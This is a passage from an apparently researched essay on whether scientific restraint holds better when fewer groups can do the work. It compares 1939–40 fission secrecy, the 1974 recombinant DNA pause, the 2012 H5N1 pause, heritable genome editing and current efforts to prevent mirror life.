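|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrons split uranium | December 1938 | Physicists and chemists in Germany, Denmark and Sweden | Yes |
| Each fission releases two or three neutrons | March 1939 | Paris and Columbia | Yes |
| Uranium-235 is the isotope that splits | March 1939 | Bohr and John Wheeler, United States | Yes |
| A reactor will run, given a suitable moderator | June 1939 to February 1940 | Groups in the United States, France, Germany and the Soviet Union | No |
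| Carbon is a suitable moderator | Spring 1940 | Anderson and Fermi, United States | No |
| A reactor can make plutonium | Spring 1940 | Turner, United States | No |
| Enough uranium-235 for a bomb can be separated | Spring 1940 | Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, Britain | No |

One or two people made each of the last three findings on the list, while groups in four countries had done the reactor calculation. None of these groups published it, but that could not keep the idea from Germany, where Werner Heisenberg had worked it out himself.

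Weart makes his strongest claim about the carbon measurement. A moderator slows neutrons so that they split uranium more readily, and it must absorb very few of them. Ordinary water absorbs too many and heavy water was very scarce, so a great deal depended on carbon, which is plentiful. In April 1940 Anderson and Fermi found that carbon absorbed very few neutrons. When Szilard asked Fermi to keep the figure secret, Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the senior physicist at Columbia, sided with Szilard. Weart thinks publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war, because German scientists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons and spent the following years trying to get enough heavy water.

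In the standard account, the German mistake was a bad measurement by Walther Bothe in January 1941. Bothe found that neutrons travelled about 35 centimetres in graphite, instead of about 50 (*Piles of piles*, 2020). Absorption varies with the inverse square of that distance, so the graphite seemed to absorb about twice as many neutrons as it should have.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) disagree in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*. They recalculated the wartime results with modern data and found neutron absorption of about 3.2 millibarns (a unit of effective target area) for pure carbon, 4.1 for the graphite in Fermi's first reactor, and 7.7 for Bothe's. Bothe's graphite really was much worse, mainly because it contained boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. The physicist Wilhelm Hanle reported the boron to the German authorities in 1941. In its review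 the next year, the German army acknowledged the impurities but concluded that purer carbon was practically impossible to make. Germany was also desperately short of coke, the raw material for graphite. The Americans managed only because they found an unusually pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania. Park and colleagues add that Fermi's 1940 figure of 3.0 millibarns was almost certainly close to the truth by accident.

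If they are right, publishing the American figure would have given German physicists a reason to suspect their graphite about a year before Hanle did, but no means of improving it. Katja Grace reached a similar view of Szilard's secrecy as a whole. *New report*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary of her study, says that his efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but that this may not have mattered because the project was far behind for other reasons. Weart mentions only in passing that the secrecy also left British reactor researchers, who were on the same side, still regarding carbon as an unlikely choice.

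Turner's paper may have been the more valuable secret. In May 1940 he sent Szilard a manuscript predicting that neutrons would turn the common isotope of uranium into a new element that could also undergo fission. He had described the easiest route to a bomb without realising it. Szilard persuaded him to delay publication, partly by implying that an official move to withhold papers was already under way. Even so, the neptunium letter revealed the first step in June, and by December Cockcroft was suggesting from England that plutonium was worth investigating.

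### Why the second attempt held

Weart's main explanation is the war. Lawrence told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier, but the country was now "essentially on a war basis". German troops were then pursuing what remained of the French army. American physicists had gone on publishing for nine months after the war in Europe began, so the defeat of France, rather than the outbreak of war, seems to have changed their minds.

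The war also changed who had to agree. In 1939 the plan needed consent from Paris, and the Americans feared that foreign rivals would publish first if they waited. By June 1940 the French, British and German groups were already keeping quiet for their own reasons. Although the field had grown, Breit had to persuade only Americans, and no foreign group could take the credit while they waited, as Joliot's could have in 1939.

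Breit's standing must have helped. Szilard had neither a job nor a home in 1939, while Breit could write to editors as the chairman of a National Research Council subcommittee. The French blamed their refusal on a weak proposal, which supports this, though they said so years later and may have found it easier than blaming their own ambition. The 1939 effort had some prestige too, since Blackett, Cockcroft and Bohr had all agreed to cooperate, but Weisskopf signed the cable.

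The other two explanations, journal control and deferred credit, are weaker than they look. The 1939 plan already included journals. Tate had agreed to cooperate, and nearly all important American physics papers went through his office. But he could not stop a French team from publishing abroad, and *Nature*, whose cooperation the British had expected, printed the decisive paper. By 1940 the American journals could block publication by every group whose consent Breit needed. Weisskopf's cable had already offered authors a way to establish priority, so deferred credit cannot explain why one attempt failed and the other succeeded. It may still have been necessary, and it was more believable when a national committee promised it.

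Two attempts are too few to show how much each change contributed. The failure in 1939 and the success in 1940 both fit a much weaker version of the window argument, in which the number of groups matters less than whether the groups outside the agreement can gain by breaking it.

### One window for each finding

The case looks less paradoxical if each finding has its own restraint window, rather than the whole field sharing one. The window for the discovery of fission closed almost at once, and the one for the release of neutrons lasted about seven weeks, from late January to mid-March 1939. The window for carbon opened more than a year later, when Anderson and Fermi made their measurement. By then the literature on fission was large, but the fact worth hiding was new and only one group knew it.

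Peierls twice faced the decision whether to publish. In June 1939 he hesitated to publish a paper on critical mass, the amount of material needed for a chain reaction. He went ahead because he thought a bomb would require separating uranium-235, which seemed improbable. The following spring he and Frisch calculated that a few kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb, and that result stayed secret.

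This reading supports part of the argument, since a secret is easier to keep when few people have it. It also weakens the advice to act early or not at all, because a growing field keeps producing new findings that could be withheld. Later chances are worth less, though, because each published result makes the next one easier to guess, as the rush of ideas after fission showed. The reading also risks explaining too much, since anyone can call a late success a new window after the fact. Testing it would require naming the finding in advance and counting the groups able to reach it. Only two to four groups could reach the neutron measurement of March 1939, so it should have been easy to keep secret, yet this was the case where secrecy failed.

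### Secrecy in a weapons race

The 1940 agreement was much less demanding than a halt to research, because physicists could keep working and share their results with selected colleagues. Szilard wanted to keep the carbon figure from Germany while using it to help build a reactor. Secrecy gave an advantage to the side of anyone who feared a German bomb, so the usual temptation to break such an agreement was weak. Badash and colleagues observe that a moratorium on fission research would have been a far more striking achievement than self-censorship.

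The agreement did not depend on goodwill for long. The National Defense Research Committee, a new government body, signed its first uranium contract with Columbia in November 1940. War work soon occupied so many physicists that Breit received hardly any papers. *Fermi at Los Alamos and the early Britain's way to nuclear energy* (Esposito, 2008) quotes Fermi's later recollection that secrecy became compulsory once the government took an interest in the bomb.

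The lack of published papers also drew attention to the secret research. In April 1942 Georgy Flerov, one of the discoverers of spontaneous fission, wrote to Stalin urging him to take up the uranium problem. Flerov had noticed that recent American, British and German journals contained nothing about fission, and had correctly inferred that scientists in those countries were working on it in secret, as the physicist Abraham Pais recounts in *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs* (1990). Here the size of the field did make restraint harder. If physicists had adopted Szilard's plan in 1935, few people would have noticed the missing papers. By 1940 fission was one of the most exciting subjects in physics, so its disappearance from the journals was easy to notice.

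It is unclear how much Flerov's letter mattered. Igor Golovin, who worked on the Soviet bomb, told an interviewer that it may have played some role. A 1995 review in The New York Review of Books of David Holloway's history of the Soviet project points to another source, a secret British report that Soviet intelligence had obtained and that concluded a bomb was feasible. Some Soviet physicists needed neither clue. In February 1941, more than a year before Flerov wrote to Stalin, Viktor Maslov urged the defence commissar to organise military work on atomic energy (*Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*).

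## Do pauses in biology hold better when fewer laboratories are involved?

Biologists have agreed to hold back from three kinds of work that alarmed many of them: splicing genes between species in 1974, making bird flu spread between mammals in 2012 and, since 2015, starting pregnancies with edited human embryos. The first two pauses held until the scientists themselves ended them. The third failed in 2018, when a Chinese researcher announced the birth of edited twins. Far more people were able to do the work in the third case, which may explain why that pause failed, but the three cases differ just as much in how long people had to wait, what they gave up and who paid for their research.

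### From a telephone call to a public letter

Recombinant DNA is DNA joined from different organisms. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, was planning to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. When she mentioned this on a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. Berg asked other colleagues for their views and postponed the experiment that autumn. Fredrickson (1991) tells the story in detail in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. Donald Fredrickson had directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of this research, during the later part of the controversy.

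Very few people could have done Paul Berg's experiment in 1971. The method took many enzymes and a lot of skill, and Berg told Katja Grace for *The Asilomar Conference* that most people expected hardly anyone to use it. About a year later, his laboratory found that an enzyme from Herbert Boyer's group in San Francisco made joining DNA easy. Boyer's group had quickly shared the enzyme with other laboratories, and Berg said the work could now "literally be a high school science experiment".

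Berg's decision did not bind anyone else, even in his own laboratory. In 1973 another of his students, John Morrow, joined Boyer and the Stanford geneticist Stanley Cohen in putting toad DNA into bacteria. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes this as an experiment that Mertz could not perform because of safety worries, although it involved no tumour virus. Cohen and Boyer later patented the method, and Mertz's part in developing it went largely unrecognised.

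In June 1973 Boyer described the new technique at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a small meeting in New Hampshire. The next morning the participants voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee. In their published letter they warned that some hybrid molecules might be hazardous to laboratory workers and the public, but they did not ask anyone to stop. The Academy turned to Berg, who met six colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 17 April 1974. Berg recalled that one of them, Norton Zinder, said that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do these experiments.

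That July, Berg's committee asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that their strain did not already have. The other would link DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The committee asked scientists only to think carefully before doing a third type, which would join ordinary animal DNA to bacterial DNA. According to Grace, the committee kept the list short partly to make it easier for others to accept.

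Restraint became harder as more people gained the ability to do the experiments, as the growth argument would lead us to expect, but the spread of that ability also created the demand for restraint. Grace reports that leading scientists became much more concerned once less skilled people could use the technique. One telephone call was enough to stop an experiment when Berg's group was nearly alone, but after the easy method became available, stopping the same kind of experiment took a public appeal, a press conference and the backing of the Academy.

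### How many laboratories complied?

No register of laboratories doing this work existed in 1974. Nearly three years later, Fredrickson's *Summary Statement* (1977) still recommended one to the US Senate so that the authorities would know who all the users were. The number of capable groups can therefore only be estimated. In September 1972, about 50 molecular biologists from 12 countries attended a workshop in Basel on the enzymes involved. Berg invited about 90 Americans and 60 scientists from 12 other countries to the conference that ended the pause. Some invitees shared a laboratory and some did other work, while many capable people must have been absent. Between 50 and 100 capable groups seems a reasonable guess.

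If there were two such groups in 1971, growth to between 50 and 100 in three years means their number doubled every six to eight months. By this rough estimate, they multiplied about twenty times faster than the life sciences as a whole grew, and a seven-month pause would have lasted about one doubling time. By 1977, laboratories in western and eastern Europe, the Soviet Union and Japan were doing recombinant DNA research.

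Everyone appears to have complied with the 1974 pause. Full compliance is better evidence of each group's restraint when many groups could have defected. If 50 groups decide independently and none defects, we can be 95% confident only that each had less than a 5.8% chance of defecting. With 100 groups, the limit is 3%. By this measure, the compliance in 1974 is impressive.

Scientists complied with the pause although they did not all agree with it. James Watson, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, signed the appeal but soon turned firmly against it, and other scientists protested at once. The field also had commercial interests, though accounts of the period sometimes suggest otherwise. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, during the pause, and Yi shows that Berg and Morrow knew about the plans. Boyer co-founded Genentech, the first well-known genetic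 engineering company, in 1976.

### Asilomar and the rules that followed

The scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, from 24 to 27 February 1975. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the meeting by telling them that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to. On the last evening, the law professor Roger Dworkin explained what might happen to them and their institutions if the research harmed someone. Grace found wide agreement that the lawyers' session frightened the scientists into producing recommendations the next day.

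The organisers had hoped to avoid a vote because they did not expect a consensus. But the participants insisted on voting, and they backed the recommendations overwhelmingly. Watson, Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg were among the few who voted against. Cohen later said that people who disagreed had been afraid to say so, and Boyer remembered the week as a nightmare. Social pressure of this kind may make a pause easier to hold in a small field, but it also makes the vote a less reliable measure of what participants believed.

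The Asilomar conference ended the pause for most experiments seven months after the July letter. Scientists could resume if they took precautions that matched the estimated risk, but a few experiments remained off limits. In June 1976 the NIH issued guidelines that were stricter than the conference's recommendations, as the NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research* explains. The guidelines applied only to research the NIH supported, until other federal agencies adopted them for their own grants.

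The rules did not stay strict for long. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, describes a general revision in 1978, two rounds of relaxation in 1980 and, in July 1981, an exemption for work with the laboratory strain of *E. coli* used in about 80% of studies. In April 1981 Baltimore, who had helped to write the 1974 appeal, and Allan Campbell proposed making the remaining rules voluntary. A working group objected, and in February 1982 the NIH's advisory committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that remained compulsory for institutions with NIH funding.

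Accounts differ about why private companies followed the rules. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* says that the Food and Drug Administration and other agencies compelled the few private laboratories then in the field to comply. Johnson describes their compliance as voluntary, and Fredrickson's testimony to the Senate supports her. A committee he chaired had reviewed existing statutes and concluded that no combination of them clearly covered all uses of the technique. Congress never filled the gap, although its members introduced at least twelve bills between 1976 and 1979.

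Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were subject to the NIH's rules, committed one of the best-known violations while racing to clone the gene for insulin. Yi takes this as a sign that patents and guidelines did little to control the technology in practice. If a funder's control were the main source of restraint, we would have expected the first serious breach at a company, which could ignore the NIH without losing a grant. Winning the race seems to have mattered more to the researchers than the NIH's control over their funding.

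In the summer of 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted all recombinant DNA research in the city for three months, and later added four more. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reports that many Harvard professors bitterly resented the delay because scientists at other universities were making discoveries in the meantime. The 1974 halt was about as long, but scientists who waited then could expect their rivals to wait too.

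### Which causes explain 1974?

Grace's only evidence that field size mattered was Rees's suspicion. She lists ten other factors that participants and observers thought important. Several of them explain the guidelines better than they explain the pause.

Almost all academic biologists had to follow the guidelines because they depended on NIH funding. Nobody enforced the earlier pause, but Grace points out that compliance with it was universal. Scientists may have guessed that the NIH would side with Berg. If so, the NIH's influence came from what scientists expected it to do, and a field with thousands of funders could not have relied on that influence.

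Fear of legislation was probably a motive from the start. Many of the scientists wanted to avoid outside control of their work, and by acting first they won public trust that made such control less likely. Commercial pressure was also low at this stage, despite Stanford's patent. Berg came to believe that the founding of Genentech and the money that followed did more than anything else to end political interest in banning the research.

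Baltimore and Berg put much of Asilomar's success down to a narrow agenda. They kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people out of the discussion and asked only whether the experiments were safe. Both thought that a conference like this would not suit a dispute such as the one over stem cells, where the disagreement is not scientific. (Scientists returned to Asilomar in 2025, where they issued a statement on mirror life.)

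The promise of an early end to the pause deserves more weight than it usually gets. Berg's committee proposed the pause and an international meeting for early 1975 in the same document, so a researcher who disagreed with the pause could reasonably decide that a few months' delay was not worth a quarrel with the leaders of the field.

The dangers turned out to be almost non-existent. Waiting may still have been reasonable, because a small chance of a catastrophe can justify a short delay. But the scientists never faced the harder task of giving up a promising line of research for good. Grace doubts that a shared feeling that the risk was moderate would have persuaded them to do so. Several participants noticed that people tended to regard their own experiments as safe and other people's as worrying. Pollack admitted that he would probably have explained away his concerns about SV40 if the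 work had been his.

### The influenza pause of 2012

H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread between them. In 2011 two groups changed the virus so that it passed through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in influenza research. Ron Fouchier led one at the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the universities of Wisconsin and Tokyo. The groups worked independently, according to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, and hoped to find the genetic changes that health authorities should watch for in wild viruses.

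In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced that they would stop such experiments for 60 days. They took a very different attitude from Berg's committee. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, describes how they defended their research as safe and important and offered the pause as a response to intense public debate. They wanted time to explain themselves and to let others settle the rules. The two leading groups had already done the experiments that caused the alarm, so the pause covered only later experiments.

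The results were published while the pause was on. A US advisory board on biosecurity had first recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the two papers without the details that could help someone misuse them. In March 2012 it reversed its position, voting unanimously for one revised paper and 12 to 6 for the other. The board had no legal power over either journal, but both had waited for its advice. Both projects also had American funding, as *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* notes, and this gave the US government leverage over a Dutch laboratory as well as an American one.

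The researchers extended their pause for almost eight months beyond the first 60 days. Three leading influenza scientists then argued that the conditions for resuming had been met in some countries and nearly met in others. One year after the original announcement, all 39 signatories and one new colleague declared the pause over. They pointed to an NIH workshop in December 2012, where officials had shown them a draft policy on funding this kind of work. The final version, which followed in February 2013, required, among other things, that the virus could evolve naturally, that the research addressed an important public health question and that no safer method would answer it.

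The pause lasted about six times as long as planned, and there is no public record of a breach. Only two groups had shown that they could do the work, but their compliance is very weak evidence that small numbers help. If each group had a 75% chance of defecting, both would still comply about 6% of the time, so this record cannot rule out even very unreliable groups. The two also had other reasons to comply, since they had signed the announcement themselves, under worldwide scrutiny, and largely to protect the future of their own field.

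Later events in the field are more informative than the pause itself. In 2014 American government laboratories reported several accidents, including shipping live anthrax that should have been inactivated and contaminating a mild flu virus with H5N1. The Cambridge Working Group, a group of scientists, called for researchers to curtail creating potential pandemic viruses until somebody had assessed the risks properly. Scientists for Science, whose members included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that such research was essential and that laboratories could do it safely.

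No new voluntary pause followed. The number of capable laboratories may have grown a little in two years, but hardly enough to explain why the people who had agreed to stop in 2012 refused in 2014. By then they had published their papers and had rules they could accept, and many of them did not believe the danger justified another delay. A pause in a small field can end quickly because only a few people need to change their minds.

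In October 2014 the US government stopped funding experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The halt lasted until the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a new policy in December 2017. The government's pause involved roughly the same laboratories as the researchers' own, lasted about three times as long, and needed nobody's consent. But agency heads could exempt urgent projects, and the pause did not cover privately funded work. Epstein observes that even the 2024 US policy applied only to government-funded research.

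### Heritable genome editing

CRISPR, a tool available since 2012 that cuts DNA at a chosen place, made it practical to alter the genes of a human embryo and thus of any descendants. In April 2015 Junjiu Huang and colleagues in Guangzhou reported the first attempt, using embryos that could not have developed to birth. That December the American and Chinese academies of science and Britain's Royal Society held an international summit in Washington. The organisers, chaired by Baltimore, concluded that laboratory research could continue, but that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with edited embryos, eggs or sperm until scientists had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and society broadly agreed that the proposed use was appropriate.

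Berg was another link with 1974, having joined Baltimore and others earlier in 2015 in a public appeal to hold back. *Trust in Science* points out that in both cases scientists talked informally, published a call for a ban on certain uses and then held a larger conference.

But the new request was much more demanding than the old one. It had no end date, and half of its condition was social agreement, which experiments can't test the way they can test whether a bacterium is harmless. Baltimore and Berg had said that the Asilomar method depended on avoiding questions of this kind. In 2015 they were unavoidable, since much of the opposition to editing embryos has nothing to do with safety.

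In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. The announcement came on the eve of the second summit, in Hong Kong, where he told his critics that he was proud of the work. A third child from an edited embryo was born the following year. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally.

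He Jiankui is a good example of the unilateralist's curse, since he seems to have believed he was helping families whose needs the rest of the field had ignored. He also plainly wanted to be first, so ambition may explain as much as misjudgement. Several American scientists knew of his intentions, and some told him privately that he was wrong, but none raised the alarm in public. In 1971, a private objection had been enough to stop Berg, who then sought out more critics. This difference may be due to the two men's characters rather than the size of their fields.

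The response was to appeal to governments instead of scientists. In March 2019 Eric Lander, Françoise Baylis and 16 colleagues from seven countries, Berg again among them, called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on clinical use. They wanted each government to pledge not to allow such use for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, each country could decide for itself, provided it gave public notice and explained its reasons. Governments never collectively adopted the plan, but many already had laws to the same effect. Baylis and colleagues reported in 2020 that 75 of 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited pregnancies from edited embryos, five of them with possible exceptions, and that none expressly permitted them. Since late 2015, the US Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for trials.

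These controls may have stopped a second defection. In June 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he was considering implanting edited embryos. Russia's health ministry called the idea premature, and he did not go ahead. A single case is weak evidence, but Rebrikov had already shown that he was willing to ignore his colleagues' opinion.

Companies have since entered the field. In 2025 Manhattan Genomics, Preventive and Bootstrap Bio were all pursuing embryo editing, and Preventive had raised about $30 million. They presented their plans as research on preventing inherited disease, and none had announced a pregnancy by the end of that year. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive had considered working in the United Arab Emirates, the kind of move to a more permissive country that Rees had feared. In May 2025 three organisations representing cell and gene therapy called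 for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing. A decade after scientists first called for restraint, the work had commercial backing, and a well-funded group no longer had to wait for support from a university or a public agency.

### Comparing the three

| | Recombinant DNA | H5N1 transmissibility | Heritable genome editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of the technique when the pause began | About three years, or two for the easy method | Months since the first success | About three years since CRISPR |
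| Capable groups | Perhaps 50 to 100 | Two proven, probably a few dozen at most | Hundreds at least |
| What people gave up | Two types of experiment | Further experiments of one type | Any pregnancy from edited embryos |
| Chokepoints | NIH funding, though nobody used it to enforce the pause | US funding and two journals | National laws and the licensing of clinics |
| Duration | Seven months, longer for a few experiments | Planned for 60 days, lasted a year | Open-ended, with the first known breach announced after three years |
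| Outcome | Universal compliance, then rules that soon relaxed | No known breach, then funding rules | One known defector, with most others still holding back |

CRISPR is cheap and widely available, so the number of groups that could produce genome-edited babies depends more on access to a clinic that can create embryos and transfer them to a patient. The United States alone has more than 450 fertility clinics. Many would need outside help with the editing, but He Jiankui also needed outside help, because he was not a doctor and had to find people who could handle the embryos and the patients.

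All three techniques were young, so age cannot explain why two pauses held and the one on embryo editing did not. The youth of molecular biology is not enough to explain why the Asilomar pause held.

The 1974 pause involved dozens of capable groups and the 2015 understanding on genome editing involved hundreds, so size differs in the expected direction, but the 2015 understanding also had to last longer. It had one known defector in its first three years. If defections happen at random, at a steady average of one every three years, the chance of none is about 82% in the first seven months and about 72% in the first year. So if the 2015 summit had asked for a pause as short as the one in 1974, it would probably have held too, even with hundreds of capable groups. One event is too few to estimate the rate precisely, but the estimate is consistent with the history, since nobody is known to have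 broken the 2015 understanding in its first year.

Restraint can also be measured per group. If 500 groups could have done what He Jiankui did, they had 1,500 group-years of opportunity between them by the end of 2018, and one group broke the pause. The recombinant DNA laboratories had only about 30 to 60 group-years in which to break theirs. On these figures, the typical fertility clinic may have been as reliable as the typical molecular biology laboratory, and the clinics' pause may have failed because so many of them had to keep it for so many years.

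However, that calculation overstates how much restraint the clinics showed. Most of them had no wish to edit an embryo, had no patient asking for it, and could have lost their licence for doing it. Many of the laboratories in 1974 wanted to do the deferred experiments at once. A better count would include only groups with the means and some motive to do the work. That number might be quite small even for genome editing, in which case the difference in size between the cases would shrink or disappear.

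The cases rule out a few stronger claims. Voluntary restraint is possible with more than a handful of groups, since dozens in at least a dozen countries managed it for seven months. Having only a handful of groups does not guarantee restraint, as the influenza researchers showed when they declined to repeat their pause in 2014. A single defection also need not end an agreement, because an edited child, unlike an escaped virus or a published genome, does not make everyone else's restraint pointless. He Jiankui's announcement of gene-edited babies led to wide condemnation, new penalties in China and a call for stronger rules, and nobody else is known to have followed him in the years immediately afterwards.

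Three cases also cannot separate the effect of a field's size from the effects of the pause's duration, commercial stakes, chokepoints and what researchers had to give up, and they are the cases people remember. A proposed pause that a field ignored would leave few traces, as would a quiet agreement between four laboratories. If failures in large fields and successes in small ones both tend to go unrecorded, the famous cases could make size look less important than it is. A fair test would list experiments that scientists had publicly called too dangerous, count the groups able to do each one at that time, and only then find out who had held back.

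## Can research be halted before anyone is able to do it?

Scientists are now trying to prevent mirror life before anyone can create it, whereas the biologists who paused their work in 1974 and 2012 already had the techniques they agreed not to use. If agreement gets harder as more groups become able to do the research, it should be easiest when none can. But a ban this early has to rest on predictions, because nobody has studied a mirror organism.

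### What biologists fear

Many molecules exist in two forms that mirror each other like a left and a right hand. Living things almost always use one form of each, with left-handed amino acids in proteins and right-handed sugars in DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Its parts should work together normally because they would all be reversed, but they would fit badly with the molecules of other living things. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains that such an organism could not arise from existing life, because evolution works in small steps and cannot reverse all of a cell's molecules at once.

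Immune systems recognise bacteria partly by the shape of their molecules, as do the viruses and microbes that prey on bacteria. Biologists fear that mirror bacteria would evade both, infect people, animals and crops, and spread through the environment like an invasive species. Most antibiotics also depend on handedness, so WHO expects only a few to work. Mirror bacteria could not digest much of the food in nature, but BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026) points out that bacteria such as *E. coli* can also live on simple compounds that have no handedness.

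The evidence for these fears is uneven. Computer simulations in *Molecular Dynamics Simulations Demonstrate Reduced Antibiotic Affinity to Mirror Bacterial Targets* support the concern about antibiotics, which bound less strongly to mirror versions of their targets. The case that immune systems would fail is weaker. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, told BBC Science Focus that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He considers drug-resistant germs the greater threat. Ireland (2026) adds in *Danger in the mirror* that immune systems tell the body's own cells from foreign ones by sugar chains whose handedness already varies between species.

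### From a warning to a funding ban

Scientists first warned of the danger of mirror life in *Science* in 1992, but funders did not treat the warning as a reason to stop. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* (Lean, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) recalls that the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis, in their book *Regenesis*, expected mirror life's isolation to make it safe, because it would neither affect other organisms nor catch their infections. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation gave $4 million to a group that hoped to design and build mirror cells, and Ireland reports that Chinese and European funders supported related work. Early warning alone therefore produced no restraint for 32 years. According to WHO, nobody assessed the risks thoroughly until building such an organism began to look possible.

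That assessment came in December 2024, when 38 scientists in nine countries published a warning in *Science* and a technical report of about 300 pages. Church was one of them, and some of the others had also spent years working towards mirror bacteria. They wrote that nobody should create mirror organisms, even with built-in containment, without compelling evidence that the dangers were not extraordinary. They also asked funders to refuse such projects. Two of the 38 later wrote in Think Global Health that, to the best of their knowledge, all research aimed at creating mirror organisms had stopped.

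Support spread quickly. After a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, nearly 100 more researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement opposing the creation of mirror life "unless future research convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks". Scientists met again at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June and in Manchester in September, where they discussed which lines of research to restrict. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee went further and recommended a precautionary global moratorium. In March 2026, *Mirror Life*, a brief from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, proposed a dedicated global forum to define red lines well before anyone can cross them.

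These endorsements are not fully independent of one another. WHO relies heavily on the work of the 38 scientists, some of whom also organised the later meetings. But Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety examined their analysis separately in 2025 and supported the main findings.

Funders have gone further than scientific bodies. Several in the United States have said they will not pay for research aimed at mirror life, though Britain's main public funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that could be misused. The strongest measure so far came on 20 July 2026, when the United States Government (2026) prohibited federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms under a wider policy on dangerous biological research. Researchers who fail to report prohibited work can lose federal funding for up to five years. But under the policy, the government only encourages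 institutions without federal money to follow similar procedures, and it acknowledges that stopping all such work in the country would require legislation.

No government had passed a law against the research by September 2026, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the American policy. An international group of experts convened by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, is drafting recommendations on where governments should set limits. The Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* lists four chairs, all serving in a personal capacity, including the president of the European Research Council and the head of a large Chinese research institute.

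Everyone appears to be complying so far, but this is very weak evidence of restraint because nobody is yet able to break the agreement. The researchers who dropped mirror life as a goal provide better evidence because they gave up an ambition and a source of grants, although they might never have achieved that goal in their own careers.

### Prevention and non-proliferation

In *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025) make one of the most direct arguments for stopping research early. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, was one of the 38 scientists who warned about mirror life in 2024. The paper compares mirror life with nuclear weapons, which the United States had already used by the time six governments agreed in January 1946 to seek a United Nations commission on atomic energy. Decades of treaties limited the spread of the weapons but did not prevent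 it. The three writers expect mirror life to be easier to control because it does not exist and offers little to anyone who makes it. Nuclear weapons gave their owners a strategic advantage, whereas the clearest benefit of mirror bacteria would be to manufacture mirror molecules for medicine, which chemists can already make without them.

The second reason seems much more important than the first. The failed attempt to keep fission research secret in 1939 showed that starting early helps little if the work could bring great benefits. Mirror bacteria would bring almost none, and they would endanger the country that released them along with everyone else.

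Cuéllar and colleagues estimate that creating mirror bacteria is more than ten years away at the current pace, but say that a concerted effort costing $500 million to $1 billion might bring it closer, perhaps with help from AI. That is 125 to 250 times the 2019 American grant. A project of this size would need a government, a large company or a very rich backer, so if the biggest funders refused, few others could attempt it today. This protection will weaken if the work becomes cheaper. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board warns that progress on mirror molecules could lower the cost and enable more people to try.

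In 2024, the 38 scientists estimated that mirror life was 10 to 30 years away. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, published by the research organisation RAND in November 2026, gives the same range. This might mean that mirror life has come no closer in two years, or that nobody has made a new estimate.

Voluntary restraint also does not stop people who want to cause harm. The two signatories writing in Think Global Health considered that an extremist group might seek mirror bacteria because they are so destructive. Scientists could design the first mirror bacteria to depend on nutrients found only in laboratories, but someone with moderate training could later remove that safeguard. The signatories therefore want to prevent anyone from gaining the ability to make mirror bacteria. This is a much larger aim than persuading capable groups to hold back, and it means stopping some research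 well before it produces a living mirror cell.

### Where to draw the line

Sebastian Oehm, another of the 38, told BBC Science Focus that making mirror life would take mirror versions of a cell's many parts and a method for assembling a living cell from non-living material. Scientists have neither, but they are pursuing both for other reasons. Dozens of groups, some of them in drug companies, have spent three decades making mirror proteins, DNA and RNA, and a large international community is trying to build ordinary cells from scratch. Banning mirror cells would not stop any current project, but banning the research that leads to them would need the consent of people with careers and products at stake.

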